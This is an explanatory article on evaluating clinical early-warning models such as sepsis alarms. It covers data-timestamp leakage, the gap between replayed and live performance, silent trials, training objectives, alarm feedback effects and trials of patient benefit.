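Patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed have the most to gain from an alarm, but standard evaluations can miss them. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never had a culture and antibiotics counts as a control, and an alarm for that patient counts as false. Wong and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. A model that relies on orders is also likely to give such a patient a low score because no one has ordered any tests. Staff who are reassured by that score could delay treatment further. Yang and colleagues warn that these gaps in the data may occur where staff or resources are short and support is most needed.

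## What else changes when a model moves from stored records to a live data feed?

A test that replays stored records can give the model information it would not have had at the bedside, even if the test scores every patient every hour and stops before clinicians act. The replay relies on each entry's timestamp, which often records when something happened to the patient rather than when the entry reached the database. Yang and colleagues call the resulting error temporal or availability leakage.

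### From the patient to the database

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a nurse who carries out a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, after finishing the round. The software fills in the planned time, 08:00, and the research database stores only that time. Suppose the task was taking a patient's temperature. In an hourly replay, the scores from 08:00 to 11:00 would all use the reading, although a live model could not use it until 12:00. The 08:00 and 09:00 scores would use the temperature before the nurse had taken it.

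A laboratory result passes through more steps. A doctor orders the test, a nurse draws the blood, and the laboratory releases a preliminary result and then a validated one. Suppose a nurse drew the blood for the surgical patient's 07:00 creatinine result at 05:55. The table shows the steps for both measurements.

| Step | Temperature | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement or blood draw | 09:12 | 05:55 |
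| Arrival in the live database | 11:31 | 07:00 |
| Timestamp in the replay | 08:00 | 05:55 |
| First hourly score to use it in the replay | 08:00 | 06:00 |
| First hourly score to use it live | 12:00 | 07:00 |

Albu and colleagues recommend using the arrival time for a model's inputs but the time of the blood draw for the outcome, because the blood reflects the patient's condition when the nurse drew it. Under this rule, the surgical patient's onset moves from 07:00 to 05:55 if it is defined as the rise in her SOFA score. The live model doesn't receive the result that defines the onset until more than an hour later. A tester who instead used the draw time for inputs and the arrival time for the outcome would date the onset at 07:00, and the model would appear to predict it at 06:00 from the result that defines it.

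Timestamps that staff enter by hand are harder to correct in a live feed. A nurse interviewed for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* described giving insulin before the doctor had updated the order, after which "the time on your records looks perfect". *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (2026) found that staff had correctly recorded the times of 83% of 1,217 operating-room events. The error rate ranged from about 10% for the first incision to 27% for the check before the procedure.

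### How much a delay costs

For each laboratory result, MIMIC-IV records when the blood was drawn and when the result reached the database. *MILM* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these timestamps to measure the delays in 3,404 intensive-care stays. The median was 65 minutes for creatinine, about half an hour for platelets and white blood cells, and three minutes for glucose. Radiology reports took a median of 3.2 hours.

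Creatinine results arrived an average of 1.2 hours after the blood draw, so an hourly replay based on draw time would give the model each result about 1.2 hours, or just over one score, too early. That is a fifth of a six-hour prediction horizon, but it can be a much larger share of the lead time. The surgical patient's alarm came 80 minutes before onset, and if it had depended on a creatinine result instead of vital signs, the average delay would have taken up 72 of those minutes.

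Chung and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a model loses when some results have not arrived. Their fine-tuned language model predicted death in hospital from the laboratory results and radiology reports of the first 24 hours in intensive care. At the 24-hour mark, 3.3% of the laboratory results and 13.5% of the reports were still pending. Withholding these lowered the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.795. Listing the pending tests and reports in the model's input, without their contents, raised it to 0.803.

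The reports may account for much of the loss. Of five other models that used only laboratory results, four lost between 0.005 and 0.008, while the fifth improved by 0.015. Differences this small could be due to chance. The models in the experiment also scored each stay only once, for an outcome that might be days away. A model that runs hourly will often produce a score while results are pending, and the newest results probably matter more when it is predicting an event within the next six hours.

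### Entries that change after the fact

Hospital databases often overwrite old values, which makes delays harder to simulate. Albu and colleagues warn that an extracted timestamp may show when someone last modified an entry, not when someone created it. Suppose the laboratory reports a potassium level at 10:00 and corrects it at 13:00. If the research database keeps the corrected value with the original time, a replay uses the correction three hours early. If it keeps the corrected value with the time of the correction, the replay has no result between 10:00 and 13:00, when the live model had the wrong one.

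Researchers can widen the difference between stored and live data by cleaning the stored records. Someone reviewing a finished record can correct a mistyped weight by hand, but nobody does this before each score when the model is live. Albu and colleagues therefore advise against corrections that a program cannot repeat in live use.

Some information arrives only after the patient has left. Hospitals typically assign diagnosis codes at discharge, and MIMIC-IV stores these codes without a timestamp. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded them from a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care, because nobody could verify that they were available by then. An audit of the study's earlier version also found the total length of stay among the inputs, and the earlier results were withdrawn and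 replaced. The timing of procedure codes is less predictable. Staff may record a catheter insertion as soon as they finish it, or a billing department may add it after discharge, and in either case the entry can show the time of the insertion.

The list of patients can also change. Hospitals give each stay a patient class, such as inpatient or observation, and may revise it during the stay. A researcher who selects stored records with the final class "inpatient" may be relying on a decision that staff had not yet made when the model would have needed to produce its first score.

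To check for programming errors, Albu and colleagues suggest processing a complete stay in one pass, then again in steps as if the data were arriving live, and comparing the results. This finds code that accidentally uses data from later in the stay. It cannot find a backdated temperature, because both runs rely on the same wrong timestamp.

### Temporal shift and infrastructure shift

When a live model does worse than its offline test, the cause may be the data feed or changes in patients and treatments since the test. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) separated these two causes in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They studied a logistic regression that estimates, once a day, a hospital patient's risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on 175,934 stays at the University of Michigan from 2013 to 2017.

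The offline test used stays from July 2019 to June 2020. Its data came from the university's research warehouse, a database that received new entries one day to one week after staff made them. The live test ran from July 2020 to June 2021 on a purpose-built feed with a delay of less than eight hours, and clinicians did not see the scores. After the live year ended, the researchers extracted the same patients' data again, this time from the research warehouse, which gave them three results for the same model.

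| Source of the data | Period | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research warehouse | 2019–2020 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research warehouse | 2020–2021 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | 2020–2021 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same kind of data from different years, so the difference between them measures temporal shift. The last two rows cover the same patients and days, so their difference measures infrastructure shift, the effect of how and when the data were extracted. The two add up to the whole performance gap:

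performance gap = temporal shift + infrastructure shift

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

A positive number is a loss of accuracy. The model ranked patients slightly better after a year, even though that year included much of the COVID-19 pandemic. The data feed reduced accuracy by more than the overall loss of 0.011. A team that compared only the first and last rows would have seen only the overall loss and might have blamed it on changes in patients.

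All these differences are small and uncertain. Only 188 of the 26,864 patients in the live year developed the infection. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the live model could have been slightly better than the offline test suggested, or considerably worse. The loss from infrastructure shift was also not statistically significant.

The equation also does not fully separate temporal shift from the effects of moving to live data. For the 2019–2020 test, the researchers selected patients by patient class. For the live year, they used the hospital's census, a running list of who was in a bed, because patient class was not stable enough to use in real time. The second extraction covered the patients from the census, so any effect of the new selection rule counts as temporal shift, although it results from the move to live data.

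Calibration followed a different pattern. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), worsened by about 0.023 between the two years but by only 0.003 between the warehouse and the live feed. Lower is better, and both scores were poor. Giving every patient a risk of 0.7%, the actual infection rate, would produce a Brier score of about 0.007. The test used each patient's highest risk score, and these were evidently far too high to read as probabilities.

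### Which inputs differed

The model had 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, and 6,178 of them (77%) differed between the live feed and the warehouse on at least one patient-day during the year. Most of these inputs rarely differed, and only 20% of all inputs did so on more than 1% of patient-days. Patients' highest scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.9.

To find out which discrepancies mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the first half of the live period, when the AUROC was 0.769.

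| Inputs taken from the warehouse | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from previous stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations within the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The biggest gain came from past medications, which one would expect to be settled by the time of a new admission. But the live system had to assemble them from two sources because the warehouse did not yet contain the most recent entries. It also used patient class to decide which earlier visits counted as inpatient stays. Location codes differed because the two systems processed the same information differently, which the hospital could fix by using the same processing code for both.

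Vital signs, the most obvious candidates for backdating, did not contribute to the loss. This is plausible for a model that scores once a day and predicts infection over the rest of the stay, because a temperature that arrives two hours late will usually still be available for the next score. For an hourly sepsis model, the same delay would affect two scores and use up a third of a six-hour horizon. The Michigan result is therefore weak evidence that late vital signs are harmless in general.

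Other inputs kept changing after they first appeared. Doctors often cancelled or altered medication orders, so the researchers switched to records of the doses patients had received, which arrive later but change less. The flags that mark laboratory results as abnormal could appear up to a day after the results, so a replay that used these flags would have them earlier than the live system did.

The live system also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, mostly because of a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers. The highest live and warehouse scores differed by more than 0.5 for 46 patients, 41 of whom were in the hospital on many of the failed days. Evaluators who replay stored records normally assume that the system never fails. Anyone calculating sensitivity from a live test has to decide whether to count patients who developed an infection during an outage as missed, which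 they were from the hospital's point of view.

### Temporal shift without a slow feed

The patient mix can change between offline testing and live use, even when the data feed adds little delay. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* tested a model that used only chest X-rays. Extracting and scoring an image took about two seconds, so delay was not an issue. In the offline test set, 20.3% of examinations preceded a deterioration within 96 hours. When the hospital ran the model silently in May and June 2020, the share was 10.1%. This drop would lower the positive predictive value even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Temporal shift resembles the move from Boston to Berlin, but it happens within one hospital.

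Live results can also match offline ones. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicts whether a child will have a short or long stay ran silently for six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports an average accuracy of 0.776, consistent with the test set result. But the model uses admission data, so late entries are less likely to affect it than a model that must track a patient's changing condition.

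### Static, replayed and live tests of one model

Few groups have tested frequently updated models in all these ways. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found only a few studies that evaluated a sepsis model under real-time conditions. One of the clearest comparisons between a static test and a replay comes from a children's hospital in Toronto, although that work was not on early warning.

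In *Needles in Needle Stacks*, Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) built neural networks to detect when staff use a catheter in an artery or a large vein, for example to take blood. Each use briefly distorts the blood-pressure signal. The static test used separate stretches of signal from a dataset in which these distortions were artificially common. For the replay, the researchers ran the arterial models on a year of continuous recordings from one bed, in overlapping windows, as they would run live. The table shows the share of arterial catheter uses that the models detected.

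| Length of each window | Static test | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| 30 seconds | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 60 seconds | 99.0% | 81.9% |
| 100 seconds | 92.4% | 17.4% |
| 120 seconds | 94.8% | 28.6% |

Little in the static test results suggested that the 100-second model would miss five out of six events in the replay. Nagaraj and colleagues think that long windows fail because a short distortion takes up only a small part of them. Even with these misses, the model's accuracy in the replay was 99.0%, because almost all windows contained no event. Some results were better in the replay than in the static test. For lines in large veins, detection with 20-second windows rose from 74.1% to 91.1%. The researchers had also chosen new alarm thresholds for the replay, so the data were not the only thing that changed.

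The researchers then ran the 60-second models live on every bed in the unit from November 2023 to February 2024. The models made more than 150 million predictions and flagged over 25,000 uses of a line in more than 400 patients. Without an independent record of when staff used the lines, there is no way to tell how many of the 25,000 were real or how many uses the models missed. The researchers had begun to compare the predictions with notes from bedside observers but had no results to report. The study therefore shows how much results can differ between a static test and a replay, but not how much live performance differs from a replay.

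### An intensive-care model running live

More direct evidence comes from BEACON, a newer version of the circulatory-failure system that Hyland and colleagues developed in Bern. BEACON now also predicts respiratory failure. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded every score it produced for 212 patients over 114 days, together with the inputs available for each score. With these records, researchers do not have to reconstruct which data the model had at the time.

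On live data, the model underestimated risk in patients whose lactate had not been measured recently, a weakness that the offline tests had missed. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when staff had measured lactate in the past two hours, but only 0.01 when the last measurement was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using recent lactate tests as a sign of doctors' concern, so its score fell as the last test grew older.

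Hyland and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They resampled their test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect. But they also excluded times when blood pressure or lactate was missing, because they could not tell whether the patient was in circulatory failure. Measurements are most likely to be out of date at those times, and a live model cannot skip them.

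BEACON also raised 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside and little data had arrived. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later had organ failure as for those who stayed stable. The hospital has since stopped sending doctors first-hour alarms. An offline test would have counted some of these alarms as correct, although they gave staff little information.

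Noori and colleagues do not compare the live AUROC with a replay of the same patients, so their study provides no hourly counterpart to the Michigan figure of 0.016. Live results for small groups also vary a lot. The AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men over the whole period, but in one 18-day stretch the difference reached 0.311. The difference then shrank, which suggests that it came from the small number of patients rather than a lasting change in the model's performance.

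### When staff can see the alarms

Everything so far applies even if nobody sees the model's scores. Once staff act on the scores, they can change the outcomes that testers use to judge the model. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would have the event. Now suppose the hospital shows staff the alarms, and early treatment prevents 60% of the events among flagged patients.

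| | Alarms hidden | Alarms shown |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged patients | 100 | 40 |
| Events among the 800 others | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| AUROC of the yes-or-no alarm | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. In the second, 60 of these patients avoided the event, so each counts as a false alarm. This lowers the model's measured accuracy, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off a model that was helping to prevent events.

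Accuracy can also rise when care gets worse, just as it can fall when care improves. If a high predicted risk of death leads a team to give up on treatment that would have worked, more flagged patients die and the predictions look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concludes that a model's accuracy after deployment does not by itself show whether the model is helping or harming patients.

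Alarms can affect the labels too. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74% after an alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times in the same patients. Noori and colleagues point out that doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves and ordered the test for that reason. But if alarms do prompt tests, they make circulatory failure easier to detect, because its definition requires a raised lactate level. Some alarms would then count as correct only because staff responded to them. The new test also gives the model a recent lactate measurement, which could keep its score high. Similarly, if a sepsis alarm prompts staff to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders provide half of the evidence for a Sepsis-3 diagnosis.

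These effects carry over into the next model if the hospital retrains on its recent records. In the example, the flagged patients had a 50% risk without treatment, but the new records show a risk of 20%. A model trained on these records would predict the lower risk for similar patients. If the alarm threshold is 25%, the new model doesn't flag them, so staff stop treating them early and their risk returns to 50%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop.

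The retrained model fits its data, but as *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains, it estimates the risk for patients whose doctors already use the old model. Doctors will probably read the score as the risk without the old model's help. The paper argues that safe retraining requires recent data on patients treated without the model's influence.

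Another approach is to give the new model the old model's prediction as an input, so that it can learn how outcomes differed depending on what doctors had been told. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tried this in simulations based on a breast cancer dataset, in which the predictions affected the outcomes. Accuracy improved greatly in some cases, but the results depended heavily on the rule for turning the model's output into a decision. With a different rule, the same model could lead to different outcomes for patients. A hospital can use this approach only if it has kept the scores that staff saw. Rerunning the old model on the research warehouse would not recover them reliably, since the Michigan scores differed between the two sources even for the same patients on the same days.

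## How should a model be trained and tested so that its figures hold at the bedside?

The errors described so far need different remedies because they arise at different stages. For example, better training examples do not correct a backdated timestamp, and testing a model on live data cannot show whether its alarms help patients.

### Training for hourly scores

Developers can start by drawing training examples at regular intervals from admission, which avoids the mismatch that lowered the AUROC of Sherman and colleagues' potassium model by 0.089. Their mortality model improved a little further when they also drew the same number of examples from each stay.

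Hourly labels have a weakness of their own. Patient A, from the earlier example, develops sepsis at hour 40. With a six-hour horizon, A's label is 0 at hour 33 and 1 at hour 34, although A's condition may hardly have changed in between. Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, found that models trained on such labels did worst around this boundary. Their method replaces the jump with a gradual rise. The model learns by minimising

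loss = − Σ [ q(t) × log s(t) + (1 − q(t)) × log(1 − s(t)) ]

over all hours t, where s(t) is the model's score. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the label y(t), which is 0 or 1, in place of q(t). In the version that worked best, the target for an hour that lies u hours before onset is

q = (e^(−γu) − e^(−2γh)) / (1 − e^(−2γh)) if u is less than 2h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is the horizon and γ sets how steeply the target rises. With h = 6 and γ = 0.1, A's target is 0.28 at hour 33, 0.35 at hour 34 and 0.86 at hour 39. A mistake at the boundary now adds little to the loss, so the model learns more from hours with a clear signal.

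Yèche and colleagues compared this loss with several others on two intensive-care tasks, predicting circulatory failure within 12 hours and predicting death within 24. They set each alarm threshold so that half of the scores above it were correct, and counted an event as caught if any score in the horizon exceeded the threshold.

| Training objective | AUPRC, circulatory failure | Events caught, circulatory failure | AUPRC, death | Events caught, death |
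|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.391 | 82.8% | 0.345 | 69.7% |
| Several horizons at once | 0.396 | 85.2% | 0.349 | 70.3% |
| Survival objective (landmarking) | 0.396 | 89.1% | 0.340 | 68.8% |
| Temporal label smoothing | 0.406 | 92.5% | 0.355 | 71.8% |

Compared with training on several horizons at once, smoothing halved the number of missed circulatory failures, from 303 to 152 out of 2,045. The gain for deaths was much smaller. Smoothing caught the additional circulatory failures an average of 104 minutes in advance, which is short for a 12-hour horizon. This fits the loss, which favours accuracy close to the event over accuracy at the edge of the horizon.

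Survival objectives use the time to the event instead of a yes-or-no label. The model estimates a hazard λ(k), the chance that the event comes k hours from now if it has not come sooner. The risk within the horizon is then

1 − (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(h))

This guarantees that the 12-hour risk is never lower than the six-hour risk. However, the model must also learn to predict events far beyond the horizon, and Yèche and colleagues suspect that errors on these events dominate training. Giving extra weight to the rare positive hours, a common remedy for imbalance, did not help on either task.

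With smoothing, the model learns to predict q, so its score is no longer the probability of an event within h hours, and a hospital that wants probabilities has to recalibrate it. The targets also still depend on the onset time, which for the woman on the surgical ward varied by almost five hours between definitions. When predicting respiratory failure, every method did little better than chance. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous labels.

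Tuning a model on local records can recover some of the accuracy it loses in a new hospital. Singla and colleagues list a 2023 study by Moor's group of 136,478 intensive-care admissions in several countries. The model's AUROC fell from 0.846 on internal data to 0.761 on external data, and tuning raised it to 0.807, recovering about half of the loss. Tuning can also fit the model to local habits, such as which patients get a lactate test, so it does not reduce the model's dependence on clinicians' suspicion.

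### From replay to live use

Each of the following tests removes an error that the one before it leaves.

| Test | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of whole stays, scored at regular times | Prediction times chosen with knowledge of the outcome | Patterns specific to one hospital or period |
| Replay at another hospital and in a later period | Reliance on those patterns | Inputs used before they would have arrived |
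| Replay using the arrival time of each input | Most of this early use of data | Overwritten entries, outages and differences between data feeds |
| Silent deployment | Mistakes in imitating the live feed | Unknown effects of the alarms on staff and patients |
| Study in which staff see the alarms | Uncertainty about those effects, if the study has a sound comparison group | Doubt about whether other hospitals would get the same result |

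Duke University's health system follows a similar order, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Its teams test a model on data from past patients, then where possible on data from a more recent period and from community hospitals, before connecting it silently to the live record. From the start, they also measure alerts per shift, the time staff need to evaluate each alert, and the cost of each false positive.

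Testers should set the alarm threshold on earlier data and leave it unchanged, because a hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows the results. Wong and colleagues set their thresholds to reach 60% sensitivity in the study data, so their results do not show what sensitivity a threshold chosen in advance would have achieved.

The first four tests all give a model credit for alarms that come after a clinician already suspects a problem, so testers have to check for such alarms separately at each step.

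### Designing a silent trial

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends running a locked model and measuring missing data, drift, delays and alert frequency. A silent trial can also expose mistakes in how researchers selected patients for the offline test. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital record system, gives the example of excluding patients based on information that became available only after the prediction time.

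*The silent trial* reports that the AUROC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 at this stage. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. This was not an early-warning model, but the example shows why a repaired model needs to be tested on new patients, because data used to find and fix its faults can no longer provide an independent test.

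In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe how they tested COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, before launch. They ran it silently while physicians reviewed its alerts in real time, and repeatedly adjusted the algorithm in response. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but they would have needed a further silent period with the final version frozen to get an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

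The length of that period should depend on the number of events rather than the calendar. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 246 cases:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, collecting about 250 cases takes about 7,500 encounters, which a busy emergency department may see within weeks. Collecting as many infections for the *C. difficile* model at Michigan would take about 16 months, because its live year included only 188. A short trial can also miss seasonal changes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital that covered 1,052 admissions, for which the researchers calculated results month by month.

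Emory Healthcare began a silent comparison of three sepsis algorithms in June 2026, with a target of 1,200 emergency patients, according to a trial record on Syfrah. If sepsis is as common among them as Wong and colleagues found at Emory, the trial will include about 44 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A sample that size is enough to reject a very poor algorithm but probably not to distinguish between two good ones, although running all three on the same patients makes the comparison more precise.

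During the trial, the system should store every score with the inputs used to calculate it. Afterward, the team can extract the same patients' data again from the research database, as Ötles and colleagues did, to distinguish faults in the feed from changes in patients.

The team should also decide in advance when to pause or end the silent trial. COMPOSER's rules for live use are a starting point. Boussina and colleagues compared the median of every input with limits taken from the training data, checked sensitivity and positive predictive value biweekly, and planned to retrain the model if its performance fell below preset thresholds. A silent trial could pause if an input's median falls outside its limits, and end if the model clearly cannot reach the minimum sensitivity or raises more alarms than staff could handle. Good early results are not a reason to end it early, since the published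 figures might then reflect only a lucky month.

Silent trials have no agreed standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found wide variation in how researchers run silent trials and which measures they use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, reached a similar conclusion. A claim that a model "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without details of the trial's methods and measures.

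### What a report has to state

To interpret an AUROC or a lead time, a reader needs to know:

- the definition of the event and the timestamps that set its onset
- how the testers chose the prediction times, and where they ended the records of controls
- which patients and hours they left out
- the prediction horizon, and whether an alarm before it counts as false
- whether each figure counts stays or scores, how much weight long stays have, and the share of positives at that level
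- the alarm threshold, the data used to set it, and any silencing period
- which alarm starts the lead time, which event ends it, how missed cases count, and how often controls set off alarms
- whether the inputs had arrived by the prediction time, which of them record clinicians' actions, and whether staff saw the scores

Two reporting guidelines cover part of this list. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers who follow it define the outcome and its time horizon, and explain how and when they measured the inputs. DECIDE-AI applies to early live evaluations of decision-support systems and focuses more on the users, the workflow and errors during use. Researchers can truthfully report a six-hour horizon for both a fixed-horizon test and an hourly test, so a reader may need more detail than these general guidelines call for to tell the two apart.

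Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI and reported far more than a single AUROC, but many earlier papers report much less. Of the 34 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, 23 did not, in the reviewers' judgment, adequately report calibration or thresholds, and four had an unclear prediction window. Only nine gave enough data at a stated threshold for the reviewers to test for publication bias.

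### Do the alarms help patients?

The best-known favourable results come from non-randomised studies. When TREWS, a sepsis warning system, was tested prospectively at several hospitals, patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours had an adjusted 18.7% relative reduction in hospital deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates this study at serious risk of bias because it compares patients whose teams responded promptly with those whose teams did not. Staff may respond faster when signs of infection are clearer or the shift is better staffed, and both can affect survival.

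This could happen even if the alert saved nobody. Suppose, for example, that 500 patients come in on well-staffed shifts, where 8% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. Another 500 come in on busy shifts, where 12% die and staff confirm 40% promptly. Mortality is then 9.3% among patients with a prompt response and 11.0% among the rest, a relative reduction of 15%. The researchers can adjust for staffing if they have measured it, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

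Boussina and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER by comparing patients with sepsis in two emergency departments before and after nurses began to see its alerts. The study included 5,065 patients from the 705 days before and 1,152 from the 145 days after. Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The reported reduction is larger, at 1.9 percentage points, because it compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts, accounting for season, patient mix and earlier trends.

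More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not happen. The prediction is plausible, since the alerts went live in December and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But with these numbers, the raw fall of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, and the benefit was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study also had no comparison group treated at the same time without alerts.

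The alerts could also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which an alert could prompt. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the additional patients were mild cases with a mortality of 2%, including them would be enough to lower average mortality from 10.3% to 9.5%. However, organ-failure scores and lactate levels at onset were almost the same in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely, and patient numbers may have risen for other reasons.

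Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the benefit. Antibiotics came about 20 hours sooner when nurses answered an alert with "will notify MD immediately" than when they closed it without an answer. But compared with unanswered alerts, antibiotics also came 19 hours sooner when nurses answered that treatment was already in progress, and 13 hours sooner when they suspected no infection, although the 13-hour difference was not quite significant. Notifying the doctor cannot explain these two differences. Patients with unanswered alerts probably differed in some other way.

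The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, which is better evidence that care changed. The alert burden was also low, at 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Randomised trials have had mixed results. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 trial in one emergency department that randomly assigned patients to have Epic alerts shown or silenced. The analysis covered 285 patients with visible alerts and 313 controls. The system recorded when each silenced alert occurred, so the researchers could compare what happened after an alert in both groups. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. Boussina and colleagues note that these patients also spent more days alive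 and out of hospital, and cite an earlier trial of another algorithm, with 142 patients, that found lower mortality and shorter stays. By contrast, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reports that a trial of the NAVOY Sepsis model with 304 intensive-care patients found no consistent mortality benefit.

Some trials randomise whole departments, because staff who see alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently. In a stepped-wedge trial, departments switch from no alerts to alerts one after another, in random order. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* used this design in four children's emergency departments to test machine-learning models that identified children at high risk of septic shock. The main outcome was treatment with antibiotics and fluid within an hour of suspected sepsis. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect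 Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 39.0% versus 38.9% for this outcome in what appears to be the same trial, with no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, a much larger stepped-wedge trial, tested a simple rule instead of a trained model. It covered 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 60,000 adults. The alert used a three-item version of the SOFA score and ran silently on each ward until a randomly assigned date. Mortality was lower once staff could see the alerts. An alert can evidently help without a sophisticated model, so a good result for a complex system does not show that its extra accuracy was responsible.

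When randomisation is impractical, a hospital can compare patients just above the alarm threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only one sets off an alarm. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* lists a study that did this for a general deterioration alert and found that escalations of care fell by 10.4 percentage points. The method doesn't measure the alert's effect on patients with much higher scores, who may need help most.

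### The cost of better tests

*AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials and careful analysis of stored records beforehand. A trial that randomises individual patients would need about 4,100 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%. San Diego's two emergency departments would take almost three years to see that many patients. Trials with a few hundred patients can measure the time to antibiotics but are too small to establish whether alerts save lives.

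Live systems also need local engineering. COMPOSER's team began exploring the project two to three years before launch and spent about six months on preparation, including staff surveys and training. The model runs on a cloud platform that tracks every patient's movements and extracts new data each hour. Another hospital with a different record system would have to repeat much of this work.

Tests on stored records are therefore still the practical way to screen ideas. Yèche and colleagues trained more than 100 models, ten for each combination of objective and task. A hospital could run a few of these silently, as Emory is doing with three algorithms, but not all. Onset-aligned tests with matched controls can also show, with little computing, whether the records contain any early signal. To choose between models, however, developers should replay whole stays, because the onset-aligned test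 can favour the wrong algorithm, as it did with extra trees on the Danish wards. A replay needs more computing than a test with one score per patient, but no additional records.
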